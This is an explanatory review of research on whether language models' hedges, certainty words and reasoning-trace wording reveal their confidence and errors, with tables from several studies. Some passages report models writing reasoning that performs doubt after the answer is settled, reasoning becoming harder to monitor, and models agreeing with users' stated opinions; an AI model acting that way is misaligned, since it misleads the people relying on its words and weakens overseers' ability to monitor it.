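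The models with the smallest errors did not necessarily use their words to distinguish levels of confidence. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro had errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but the coefficient of variation of its markers was only 0.08, so they all stood for nearly the same level of confidence. That makes a small error easy to achieve.

The table shows how much the MIC of four hedges changes across three datasets for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. SimpleQA has short factual questions chosen to be difficult, PopQA has questions about people and works that are often obscure, and SciQ has multiple-choice science questions.

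| | SimpleQA | PopQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The model's choice of hedge carries some information about its internal confidence, but the type of question matters far more. On every dataset here, "possibly" goes with lower confidence than "probably" and "likely", which are almost interchangeable. Yet the model's "possibly" on a science question goes with much higher confidence than its "probably" on a SimpleQA question.

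Liu and Cohan's models ranked their markers much more consistently across datasets than those of Liu and colleagues, but this was mostly due to the unhedged sentences. With them included, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and at least 0.68 for all but two of the models. When Liu and Cohan left them out, the correlation fell to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini-3-Flash. It did not fall for Qwen3-1.7B or Llama3.3-70B. The median over all 13 models was then 0.39, closer to the 0.21 that Liu and colleagues found.

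An invented example shows how one item can have such a large effect. Suppose unhedged sentences have the highest internal confidence on two datasets, but the order of "probably", "might" and "possibly" on one dataset is reversed on the other. The rank correlation between the datasets is 0.2 with the unhedged sentences and −1 without them. For most of these models, then, whether a sentence contains a hedge is a more stable signal than which hedge it contains.

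A hedge can mislead readers about a model's confidence. On SciQ, GPT-5's sentences with "most likely" had a higher average internal confidence (0.81) than its unhedged sentences (0.74).

### Hedging on request

Liu and Cohan's prompt told the models to convey their uncertainty by "precisely hedging" the answer, with at most one marker per sentence. Such an instruction can produce hedges that a model would not otherwise write. For example, Qwen3-32B answered that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, and none of its 20 other answers contradicted this. Without the instruction, it might well have left the word out. The results therefore show how models hedge when asked to, and unprompted hedges might be more or less informative.

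The researchers also tried a prompt that described the model as having excellent awareness of its own uncertainty. In earlier work, this wording had brought models' hedges closer to what people understand by them. Here, it made the markers less distinct. The coefficient of variation fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama3.1-8B. A prompt can apparently make a model's hedging sound more suitable to people while making its choice of words less informative.

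The method of measuring internal confidence may also distort the results. If the judging model cannot determine whether a repeated answer agrees with the sentence, that answer counts as half a contradiction. A sentence's score could therefore drop to 0.75 because ten of the 20 other answers don't mention a detail in it, even if none of them disagree. This may partly explain why GPT-5's unhedged sentences scored low. A strong hedge can raise the score, because a sentence that asserts little is hard to contradict. For example, Qwen3-32B's statement that it was "uncertain" whether the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade had an internal confidence of 1.00.

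Liu and Cohan also found that the markers in wrong answers generally had lower MICs than those in right answers, so the choice of marker still carried some information about error.

### Assertiveness beyond single words

An explanation can sound assertive without certainty words, for example because its sentences are short and declarative or because it leaves out alternatives. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, therefore scored whole texts. Fourteen people rated the assertiveness of 800 texts, including online comments, persuasive arguments and explanations by a language model. The researchers then trained several models to predict the ratings. A version of GPT-4o did best in the original tests, with less than half the squared error of earlier methods.

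They applied it to GPT-4's explanations of whether political statements were true. The statements came from LIAR, a collection of 12,800 claims fact-checked by PolitiFact. For each one, GPT-4 gave a verdict, an explanation and a score for its own uncertainty. The rank correlation between the assertiveness of the explanation and the model's certainty was 0.3. The certainty scores varied widely, while the assertiveness scores clustered near the middle, so the explanations sounded similarly assertive whether or not GPT-4 was certain of its verdict.

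The rank correlation of 0.3 compares two ways in which GPT-4 expressed confidence, in prose and as a number. It doesn't measure how often the assertive explanations were wrong, although the paper's abstract describes the result as a mismatch between confident language and "actual accuracy". The researchers did use fact-checked examples to convert GPT-4's uncertainty scores into better estimates of the chance that a verdict was right. But this conversion normally changes only the size of the scores, not their order, and a rank correlation depends only on the order.

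A survey of 467 people in the United States confirmed that the scoring model measured something readers notice, since its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with people's own ratings of assertiveness. The scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with GPT-4's certainty in this part of the study, but that figure exaggerates the mismatch. The researchers had GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation, and these changes were unrelated to GPT-4's certainty, so they were bound to weaken the correlation. For the original explanations alone, the correlation with certainty was 0.14 for the scoring model and 0.19 for the human ratings. Both are still low, and neither is statistically significant.

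### What "likely" means

People usually take "likely" to mean a probability of about 65% to 70%, and models seem to interpret it similarly. Liu and Cohan had Gemini-2.0-Flash rate how decisive sentences with various hedges sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with the probabilities that people assign to those hedges. For "likely", the model's average rating was 0.71 and the human median was 0.70. For "almost no chance", the figures were 0.03 and 0.02.

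Models' own use of "likely" is much less regular. When Qwen3-32B used the word, its average internal confidence ranged from 0.57 to 0.96, depending on the dataset. A model can therefore identify what a hedge conveys to people and still not use hedges accordingly.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, examined this difference word by word. They compiled a table from earlier psychological research of the probabilities that people attach to 115 markers, with an average of 336 human ratings per marker. They scored a model's answer by averaging the probabilities of its markers. An answer with "I think" (0.63) and "very likely" (0.853) would get a confidence of about 0.74.

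They then tested how well these scores separated right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the human values did better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The AUROC there was 0.41, so GPT-4o's wrong answers tended to sound slightly more confident than its right ones.

The researchers also developed a method called VOCAL, which replaces the human values with ones fitted to each model. It uses a set of answers known to be right or wrong and adjusts each marker's value so that right answers score high and wrong answers score low. Because some markers are rare, it also pulls the values of similarly spelled phrases towards each other. The table shows some of the values for GPT-4o on the science questions of SciQ.

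| | People | GPT-4o (fitted) |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |

By these values, GPT-4o's "I think" is a better sign of a correct answer than its "almost certain", and its "likely" is the worst sign. The values come from the correctness of GPT-4o's answers, so they don't show how GPT-4o interprets the words. They probably aren't the chances that an answer is correct either. All the fitted values that Duan and colleagues list for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31, and they run from exactly 0 to 1. This suggests that the researchers stretched a narrower range of values to fill the whole scale. If so, the 0.000 for "likely" means only that it ranked last.

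The order may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from a single dataset and the two studies of marker stability found that such orders change. The data were also apparently too sparse to distinguish all the markers, since "confident", "positive" and "sure" have exactly the same fitted value, as do "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely".

Fitted values worked better than human ones. On GSM8K, they raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.41 to about 0.6. In six comparisons across three datasets and three models, their AUROC ranged from 0.573 to 0.717. In five of the six, they did better than two methods based on the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer.

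The test conditions were favorable, since the models had been told to express uncertainty and VOCAL had learned from answers to the same kinds of questions. Even so, a random right answer scored higher than a random wrong one at most about 72% of the time. Values fitted to one model also worked on others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on SciQ, so different models seem to share some habits of hedging. But the training and test questions both came from SciQ, so this does not show that the habits carry over to other subjects.

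### The 34% claim

According to a widely repeated statistic, models are 34% more likely to use confident language when they are wrong than when they are right. If this were true, confident wording would be a warning sign. *Your AI Sounds Most Confident Right Before It's Wrong*, a post by Yaseen on the developer site DEV Community, gives "definitely", "certainly" and "without question" as examples. The post names no study, model or set of questions for the figure, and no study that measured it has been found.

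Without a study, it is also unclear what the 34% increase means. It could be a rise from 1% of answers to 1.34%, which few readers would notice, or from 50% to 67%. The result would also depend on which words count as confident and whether the prompt asked for them. The figure is therefore not evidence about how models word their errors.

In the data from Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, boosters were more common in right answers than in wrong ones. They appeared in 17% of wrong answers and, based on a calculation from the paper's other figures, roughly 24% of right ones. This might not hold for newer models, or for answers to ordinary questions that don't ask the model to state its certainty.

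The closest real finding to the 34% claim concerns confidence ratings rather than word choice. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) asked models from four families, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, to rate their confidence in their answers. The models gave higher ratings to fabrications than to correct answers. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, meaning that a correct answer received a higher rating than a fabrication in only about a third of comparisons. A detector that treated high ratings as a warning would have had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.72.

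A model can give a high confidence rating to an answer that contains no words like "definitely", so this result does not show that fabrications contain more of them. The comparison also involves fabrications, which include completely invented facts. The ratings might follow a different pattern for more ordinary mistakes, such as naming the wrong capital of Tanzania.

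## Uncertainty words in a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their working before they answer, sometimes over thousands of words. This reasoning trace may be a better place to look for doubt than the answer. Models hedge in their traces without being told to, whereas most of the models in the previous experiments hedged because researchers had told them to express uncertainty. Training also puts less pressure on the wording of a trace. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers mainly reward reasoning models for reaching the right result, so a trace informs a reader only incidentally. A model could therefore write "Dar es Salaam is the largest city, but is it the capital?" in its trace and then answer "Dar es Salaam" without a hedge.

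### Hedging rates on two tests

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) looked for such doubts in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many subjects, and 4,428 mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. Both got about 9% of the exam questions and about 70% of the mathematics problems right. The models also stated their confidence as a percentage, which was off by about 80 percentage points on average on the exam.

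Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones answer far more of the exam correctly, so the 9% is not evidence about current systems. Developers and evaluators, including OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, also report that newer models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

The hedging rate of a trace is the share of its sentences that contain at least one hedge. The hedge list has 42 entries, including "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "it seems that". It also includes "should", "would", "almost" and "rather", which often express no doubt in mathematics, as in "The total should equal 12". Counting such uses as hedges probably weakens any measured link between hedging and errors.

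In all four combinations of model and test, traces with more hedging reached the right answer less often. The table gives the correlation between hedging rate and accuracy, and its square, the share of the variance in accuracy that hedging explains. The last column estimates the AUROC of a detector that uses only the hedging rate, assuming the rates in right and wrong traces follow bell curves of equal width.

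| | Correlation | Variance explained | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | −0.24 | 5.8% | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | −0.14 | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Humanity's Last Exam | −0.10 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Humanity's Last Exam | −0.04 | 0.2% | 0.54 |

The strongest correlation explains only about 6% of the variance, and the weakest is not statistically significant. A correlation shrinks when almost all answers are wrong, so the exam correlations understate the link between hedging and error. The estimated AUROC corrects for this, and by that measure DeepSeek-R1's hedging predicts error on the exam as well as Claude's does on the mathematics problems. At best, hedging in traces seems to be a somewhat better sign of error than hedging in final answers, for which Sadi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.56.

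### "Guess", "stuck" and "hard"

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also examined every common word in the traces, whether or not it was on the hedge list. They calculated each word's relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = accuracy of answers whose traces contain the word ÷ accuracy of all answers.

A value of 1 means the word makes no difference. The researchers grouped the forms of a word together, so "guess" includes "guessed". "Exam" in the table is Humanity's Last Exam.

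| | R1, exam | Claude, exam | R1, Omni-MATH | Claude, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "guess" | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| "stuck" | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| "hard" | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| "probably" | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "position" | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| "on" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The clearest result is for DeepSeek-R1 on Omni-MATH. It got 72.5% of all the problems right, but only about 30% of those where its trace contained "guess". The exam figures are much less certain because the models got so few exam questions right. For example, the margin of error for Claude's "stuck" is ±0.32, so the word may be unrelated to accuracy.

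The researchers found no equally good sign of a right answer. Only "so" had above-average accuracy in all four columns, which they attribute to chance. "Certain" was even associated with errors on Omni-MATH, perhaps because mathematicians use it in phrases like "a certain number," which don't express confidence.

To test whether words could predict errors, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the 25 words most consistently linked to wrong answers. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it classified about 68% correctly on Omni-MATH and 61% on the exam. A network trained on one of these and applied to the other was right 61% to 62% of the time. A much simpler rule, predicting an error whenever the trace contained "complexity", "guess", "stuck", "hard" or "involved", was nearly as accurate, at 65% on Omni-MATH and 61% on the exam.

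These results are far better than those based on the models' stated confidence, which were barely above 50%. But the comparison puts stated confidence at a disadvantage. If a model gave 80% confidence, for example, the researchers randomly predicted "right" with 80% probability and "wrong" with 20%, which adds noise. Sorting the answers by confidence and flagging the lowest as wrong would have been a better test. The researchers also appear to have chosen the 25 words using all the data, including the answers in the test sets, so the network's results may be slightly too high.

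### Length, subject and difficulty

The word "on" expresses no doubt, but its relative accuracy on Omni-MATH is below 1 for both models, probably because of trace length. Longer traces are more likely to contain any given word, and on Omni-MATH they were more often wrong. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about 6% for every additional 1,000 words, and Claude's by about 3%. Length probably doesn't explain the far lower relative accuracy of "guess", and it affects the hedging rate less because that rate is a share of sentences.

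The subject of a problem can have a larger effect. DeepSeek-R1 solved 58% of the problems in discrete mathematics, which includes counting and arranging things. If a word appeared in every discrete problem and in no others, its relative accuracy would be 58 ÷ 72.5, or 0.80, even if it had nothing to do with doubt. The relative accuracy of "position" is exactly 0.80, and that of "probably" is only slightly lower. The list of 25 words also includes "four", "per" and "called", so the neural network may have partly learned which kinds of problem were difficult for the models.

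Hedging may also reflect the difficulty of the question. The typical hedging rate was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on the exam, so the models apparently hedged more on harder questions, where they also make more mistakes. Hedging would then go with errors even if the trace contained no more information than the question itself. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain their results.

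Someone who knows nothing about the questions could still use such a signal. But it would add little for a reader who can already see that a question is hard, and it could not show which of two attempts at the same question is wrong.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, controlled for differences between questions, including difficulty, by comparing attempts at the same question. They had each reasoning model answer every question 100 times and left out the questions it always got right or always got wrong. For two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, hedges such as "perhaps" and "might" were more common, relative to length, in wrong traces than in right traces for the same question. So were "however", "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm".

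Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier on these words and reported F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for the two models. F1 combines the share of right answers that a classifier finds with the share of its "right" labels that are correct. These scores are not very informative on their own, because a classifier that labeled every answer "right" would also score 0.86 if 76% of the answers were right.

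*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found a similar but less consistent result after controlling for the question, the model and the length of the trace. On the H-ARC tasks, wrong traces had 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. On the Cortes tasks, the estimated difference was 0.82, but too imprecise to rule out zero. Self-corrections were not significantly more common in wrong traces on either set. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that when models label classroom talk and write a short explanation for each label, tentative words are also more common in the explanations of wrong labels.

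### The trend of hedging

A hedging rate ignores where in a trace the hedges occur. But a model that starts with several possibilities and settles on one seems more likely to be right than a model that hedges more as it works. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) built a detector called TRACT on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. TRACT calculates eleven features from the text of ten traces for each question.

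One of TRACT's features is the trend in hedging, which it measures by counting the hedges in each step of a trace and fitting a straight line through the counts. If a trace has five steps with 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 hedges, the slope is 3.5, meaning the line would rise by 3.5 hedges over the length of the whole trace. Reversing the order would change the slope to −3.5 but leave the hedging rate the same. The counts are not adjusted for the length of the steps, so the slope can also rise because later steps are longer. The list of hedges includes "however" and "although", which often express contrast rather than doubt.

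The other features are in three groups:

- Structure includes the trend of hedging, changes in the length of steps, and the number of steps in the longest of the ten traces.
- Coherence covers question marks, words per step, and how often a step is no longer than the one before it.
- Content mainly compares the ten traces with each other. It measures how many words they share halfway through and at the end.

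The features have fixed weights of equal size within each group, so TRACT does not need examples of right and wrong answers to learn from. The score for a question, which is higher when an error is more likely, is

score = structure + (1 − α) × (coherence + content), with α = exp(−(w − 28)² ÷ 100),

where w is the average number of words per step. When steps have about 28 words, α is close to 1 and only structure counts. With 10 words per step, α is about 0.04 and all three groups count almost fully. The reason for this adjustment is that the same feature can mean different things in different styles. A question mark may be a sign of confusion in terse notes, but part of a careful explanation in longer prose.

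Zollicoffer and colleagues suspected that many detectors that are meant to assess reasoning depend on the final answer instead, so they devised two tests. In the first, called FORCE, they replaced the final answer in every trace with the correct one and left the reasoning alone. In the second, called REMOVE, they deleted the steps that stated the answer. A trace still counted as wrong if its original answer had been wrong. A detector that uses the reasoning should do about equally well in both tests.

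The tests compared TRACT with seven other detectors on five models and four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. TRACT's average AUROC was 0.67 with the answer replaced and 0.68 with it removed. The highest averages among the other detectors were 0.57 and 0.60, respectively. RACE, one of those detectors, also uses the reasoning, but its results varied widely. For Gemma-3-27B on graduate-level science questions, its AUROC was 0.24 with the answer replaced and 0.59 with it removed.

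TRACT's results varied widely, from 0.45 for Amazon's Nova Pro to 0.84 for Nemotron-30B, both on puzzles about tracking objects that people swap. The tests also favor TRACT. It discards the steps that announce the answer before calculating its score, so changing those steps has little effect. A detector that only measures how often the ten answers agree can't tell right from wrong when they are all the same, and its AUROC with the answer replaced was 0.50 in every combination. In practice, the original answers are available, and their agreement is useful.

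### What repeated sampling contributes

TRACT could work well without relying much on hedges. Its content features compare the words of repeated traces, much as measures of internal confidence compare repeated answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the content features alone had an average AUROC of 0.80, about the same as the full detector's 0.79 on unaltered traces. Hedging trends and step lengths apparently added nothing there. The content features were also especially informative on the science questions, with an AUROC of 0.68.

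Structure did best on questions about cause and effect, where it reached 0.66 on its own. But structure includes the length of the longest of ten traces, so it also depends partly on repeated sampling. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test the hedging trend by itself, so its contribution is unknown.

Adding a measure of agreement between final answers improves the results further. The researchers used a statistical model to combine TRACT with each competing method, and report gains of 5 to 20 points in AUROC, depending on the language model. These gains are overstated because they use whichever competing method did best on each set of questions. Combining TRACT with only the simplest method, which counts repeated answers, raises its average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79. Part of that gain may come from the statistical model, which learned its weights from labeled answers, while TRACT's weights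 are fixed.

For a reader with a single trace, the word counts from Vanhoyweghen and colleagues are more relevant than TRACT. A reader who can generate ten traces can also compare the ten answers, and would need to know how much the hedges add to that comparison.

### "Wait" before and after the answer is settled

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "but" partway through their reasoning. A model may already have settled on an answer when it writes these words, even though they suggest that it is changing its mind. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues give an extreme example in a post on the Alignment Forum. Qwen3-32B worked out that the answer to a problem about ice-cream flavors was 16, then checked it 13 times, often starting with "But wait", without ever changing it.

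Boppana and colleagues investigated whether such moments reflect real uncertainty. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations which answer it would eventually choose. Running a probe at each step of a trace shows how firmly the model is committed to an answer at that point. They used another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to mark the steps that corrected or reconsidered an earlier step, or that contained a sudden insight.

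Sometimes the probe's prediction and the text changed together. On a question about the programming language Python, DeepSeek-R1 first favored the answer for Python 2. It then wrote in its trace that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. But on a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the beginning, while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

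The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* states that changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the paper's data show a smaller difference. The researchers classed a trace as highly confident if the probe started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed course 0.020 times per step in highly confident traces and 0.045 times per step in the others. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were 0.053 and 0.096. Both models thus changed course about twice as often in the less confident traces, but they also did so in the highly confident ones.

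In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence. In most traces, confidence rose sharply after a single sentence, and the answer hardly changed after that. They call this point the commitment boundary. It often came after only 13% to 23% of the trace in a version of Google's Gemma 4, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B.

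To check that the later text matters less, they changed 20% of the numbers on one side of the boundary in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they changed numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the trace, and in 95% when they changed numbers after the boundary and left the earlier part intact.

The researchers then counted how many sentences had "wait", "but", "check" or a similar marker among their first three words. These markers were about as common after the boundary as before it, and none became consistently more or less common across the three models. A "wait" therefore does not show that the answer is still undecided.

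The two findings, which seem to conflict, come from different comparisons. Boppana and colleagues compared whole traces and found more changes of course in those where the model was less sure. Scalena and colleagues compared the earlier and later parts of each trace. They also excluded traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 50 percentage points. These exclusions would have removed many of the traces that Boppana and colleagues classed as highly confident.

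Suppose a model writes two traces of 100 steps. In one, it has settled on the answer from the start and writes "wait" twice. In the other, it settles at step 50 and writes "wait" twice before then and twice after. The less certain trace has twice as many "waits", as in the first study, but they are equally common before and after the answer is settled, as in the second. The frequency of "wait" would then indicate something about how uncertain the model was at some point during the trace, but not when the uncertainty ended.

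Another result from Boppana and colleagues supports this explanation. They looked for changes of course within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's prediction and found no consistent pattern. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as at other times on general-knowledge questions, but not on harder science questions. The explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly, and the two used mostly different models and different ways of identifying a change of course.

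Both studies are also about whether a model has committed to an answer, not whether the answer is correct. A model can settle early on a wrong answer, and any "wait" it writes afterwards adds to the hedges and markers in its trace with no real chance of leading to a correction.

### Word counts and model judges on unfamiliar data

Ivanova and colleagues compared a language model that read whole reasoning traces with a method that counted words, using nine tasks. Seven were yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a model was about to stop reasoning or had agreed with a user only because the user had stated an opinion. None of the nine was to decide whether an answer was right.

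The word counter weighted words by TF-IDF, a standard method that favors words that are frequent in one trace but rare in the others. A simple classifier then learned from labeled traces which words went with each outcome. It could use any word, including hedges. The judge, GPT-5.2, read the traces with or without a few labeled examples. The researchers also tested several kinds of probe. They scored each method by multiplying the share of positive cases it identified by the share of negative cases it identified. Guessing scores 0.25, a perfect method scores 1, and a method that always answers "yes" scores 0.

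The word counter and the probes did better on average than the judges on data unlike the examples used for training or tuning. The researchers caution that seven tasks are too few for a firm ranking, and the order changed from task to task. The judges did worst at predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They predicted that it would in at least 93% of the unfamiliar cases, but it did so in only half. This is difficult to predict because the model often seems to have finished and then starts another check, as in the trace about ice cream.

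The word counter also held up best at detecting agreement with a user's opinion. All methods got worse when the researchers switched from moral dilemmas to questions about whether comments were sarcastic, and the judges and probes did no better than chance. The word counter may have been detecting uncertainty rather than the agreement itself, because models were less sure of their answers when the user's opinion had swayed them. A measure of that uncertainty alone had an AUROC of 0.83.

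In a similar task, the prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. The word counter's score fell from 0.65 on familiar data to 0.40 on questions about everyday physical tasks. GPT-5.2, given no examples, fell from 0.77 to 0.46 but stayed slightly ahead. The judges were also better at telling whether a trace was unusually long for its question.

When the task was to recognize answers that a model rarely gives to a question, the word counter kept 98% of its score on unfamiliar data, but it was no better than guessing to begin with. Its score fell from 0.246 to 0.241, and guessing gives 0.25.

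The task most relevant to certainty markers was predicting from a trace whether Qwen3-32B would later rate its confidence higher or lower than usual for that question. The word counter and the probes did best on ethical dilemmas similar to their training examples, though no method scored above 0.48. On mathematics puzzles, the word counter and most of the probes scored almost zero. When Qwen3-32B rated its confidence, its input included its written answer but not the earlier trace, so the rating could not draw on any doubt expressed only in the trace.

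## Word categories in models' explanations of classroom labels

Models can write a short explanation alongside an answer, as well as a reasoning trace before it. Researchers often ask for such explanations when they use models to sort large amounts of text into categories. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues tested whether the wording of these explanations shows which labels are wrong. A classifier given only the explanations correctly judged whether a label was right 81.1% of the time. According to the abstract, explanations of wrong labels were five times as likely to contain hedging as explanations of correct ones.

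Most of the words known to predict errors in this study describe what a teacher did rather than how sure the model was, although the results together seem to show that models hedge when they mislabel something and that the hedges reveal the error.

### The labeling task

The texts were 63 transcripts of school mathematics lessons. Experts had labeled the teachers' utterances with six "talk moves", ways of getting students to contribute and reason. For example, a teacher who repeats a student's words is Restating, and one who asks for a justification is Pressing for Reasoning. The experts' agreement with each other scored above 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

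GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro received definitions of the six moves but no examples. They had to explain a label only when they assigned one, which produced 30,300 explanations for about 10,500 different utterances. A label was right if it matched the experts' label. Nothing in the task encouraged the models to deceive, so the wrong labels are errors rather than lies.

This design leaves out talk moves that a model overlooks, because the model writes no explanation for them and there is no wording to check. In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025) tested the same four models on the same sample of lessons, with nearly the same instructions. The models missed 75% to 92% of cases of Keeping Everyone Together, in which a teacher gets students to listen to each other.

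### What the classifier's score means

The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. Ahtisham and colleagues trained it on the words in 24,190 explanations and tested it on the other 6,110. Its F1 score was 0.83, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The classifier's precision is 0.807, meaning that 80.7% of the explanations it puts in a class belong there. Its recall is 0.854, meaning that it finds 85.4% of the explanations that belong in a class.

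The paper is inconsistent about which class these figures describe. In the abstract, recall is the share of wrong labels that the classifier caught, but in the results section it is the share of right labels that the classifier kept. The second reading is more likely. A separate classifier for Pressing for Reasoning had an F1 of 0.48, and 15% to 17% of those labels were right in Vanacore and Kizilcec's study. If F1 measured success at finding wrong labels, a rule that called every label wrong would score about 0.91, nearly twice the trained classifier's score.

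The paper doesn't state how many labels were right overall, but precision, recall and accuracy together imply that the scored class made up about 54% of the test set. If that class is the right labels, the results were approximately these:

| | Classified as right | Classified as wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 2,820 | 480 | 3,300 |
| Wrong label | 670 | 2,140 | 2,810 |

The classifier then caught 76% of the wrong labels, not 85%. Calling every label right would give an accuracy of 54% and an F1 of 0.70. The classifier did much better than that, though its F1 of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks. It would also raise many more false alarms where errors are rarer. If 10% of labels were wrong and the classifier performed as well on each class as it did here, only about 37% of the labels it flagged would be wrong.

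Another possible problem is that several models explained the same utterance. With a purely random split, the classifier could be trained on GPT-5's explanation of an utterance and tested on o3's explanation of the same one. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, did not rule this out. The version published in June adds that the researchers kept each transcript entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The size of the test set is consistent with this, since it has 6,110 explanations and a random fifth would have 6,060.

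Repeated utterances therefore probably did not inflate the result. But the reported margin of error of ±0.009 is probably too small. It is about what one would get by treating all 6,110 explanations as independent, although explanations from the same lesson have a lot in common and a fifth of 63 transcripts is only about 13.

### Tentative, causal and "insight" words

Ahtisham and colleagues also used LIWC to count four categories of words. Explanations of wrong labels had more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and more "insight" words, such as "think" and "know". Explanations of right labels had more causal words, such as "because" and "therefore" (0.18 per 100 words, compared with 0.12 for wrong labels). The rate of contrast words, such as "but" and "however", did not differ significantly (1.63 per 100 words for right labels and 1.74 for wrong ones).

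The researchers conclude that models hedge when they are unsure and fill gaps in their logic by narrating their own thinking. They call causal words the primary predictor of a right label, but these words were extremely rare. In *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015*, Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues (2015) report an average of 1.40 causal words per 100 across six kinds of ordinary text, about eight times the rate in explanations of right labels. If each explanation had 20 words, a causal word would appear in about one in 28 explanations of right labels and one in 42 explanations of wrong ones. A detector that used only these words would have an AUROC of about 0.51.

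Tentative words in an explanation can express doubt about something other than the label, as the paper's own example of a hedge shows. Gemini wrongly labeled an utterance and explained that the teacher was rewording a student's question to make clear that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Ahtisham and colleagues read "might not be" as a sign that the model was uncertain. But Gemini was reporting a doubt from the lesson about the volume of a floating object, and it expressed no doubt about the label. The explanation also contains "because", which the paper treats as a sign of a correct label, although this label was wrong.

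In the paper's example of a correct label, Gemini wrote that the teacher "explicitly asks the student to provide the reasoning ('why') for their answer". The explanation sounds more certain, but it also describes a simpler event. It is easier to leave out "might" when describing a teacher who asks "why?" than when describing one who rephrases a student's tentative idea.

The insight words have the same problem. The paper gives "I think" and "I realize" as examples of a model describing its own thinking. But in its example of a wrong explanation for Pressing for Reasoning, the teacher is "eliciting explanation of their thinking", where "their" refers to the students. The definition of this move in Vanacore and Kizilcec's prompt also mentions students sharing their thinking. If the models assigned this label too often and repeated its definition each time, wrong explanations would contain more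 insight words even if no model ever described its own thinking.

*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) found that this kind of miscounting can create a false pattern. Counts of certainty words suggested that four speakers sounded more certain when they were more negative. When a language model classified 32,625 of their sentences by meaning, this link was not significant for any of them. For two, negative statements were associated with hedging instead.

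### Words that describe the task

Ahtisham and colleagues also list words that predicted whether each kind of label was right. The table compares these words with shortened definitions from Vanacore and Kizilcec's prompt. The last column gives the share of labels that the four models got right in Vanacore and Kizilcec's study, as a range from the lowest model to the highest.

| Label | What the teacher does | Words in right explanations | Words in wrong explanations | Labels right |
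|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating | Repeats a student word for word | "verbatim", "repeats", "exactly" | "clarify", "rephrase", "confirm" | 42–63% |
| Revoicing | Repeats a student but adds to or changes the wording | "paraphrases", "repeats", "wording" | "question", "check", "understanding" | 25–32% |
| Pressing for Accuracy | Asks for a mathematical contribution or term | "precise", "specific", "term" | "check", "confirm", "correctness" | 58–65% |
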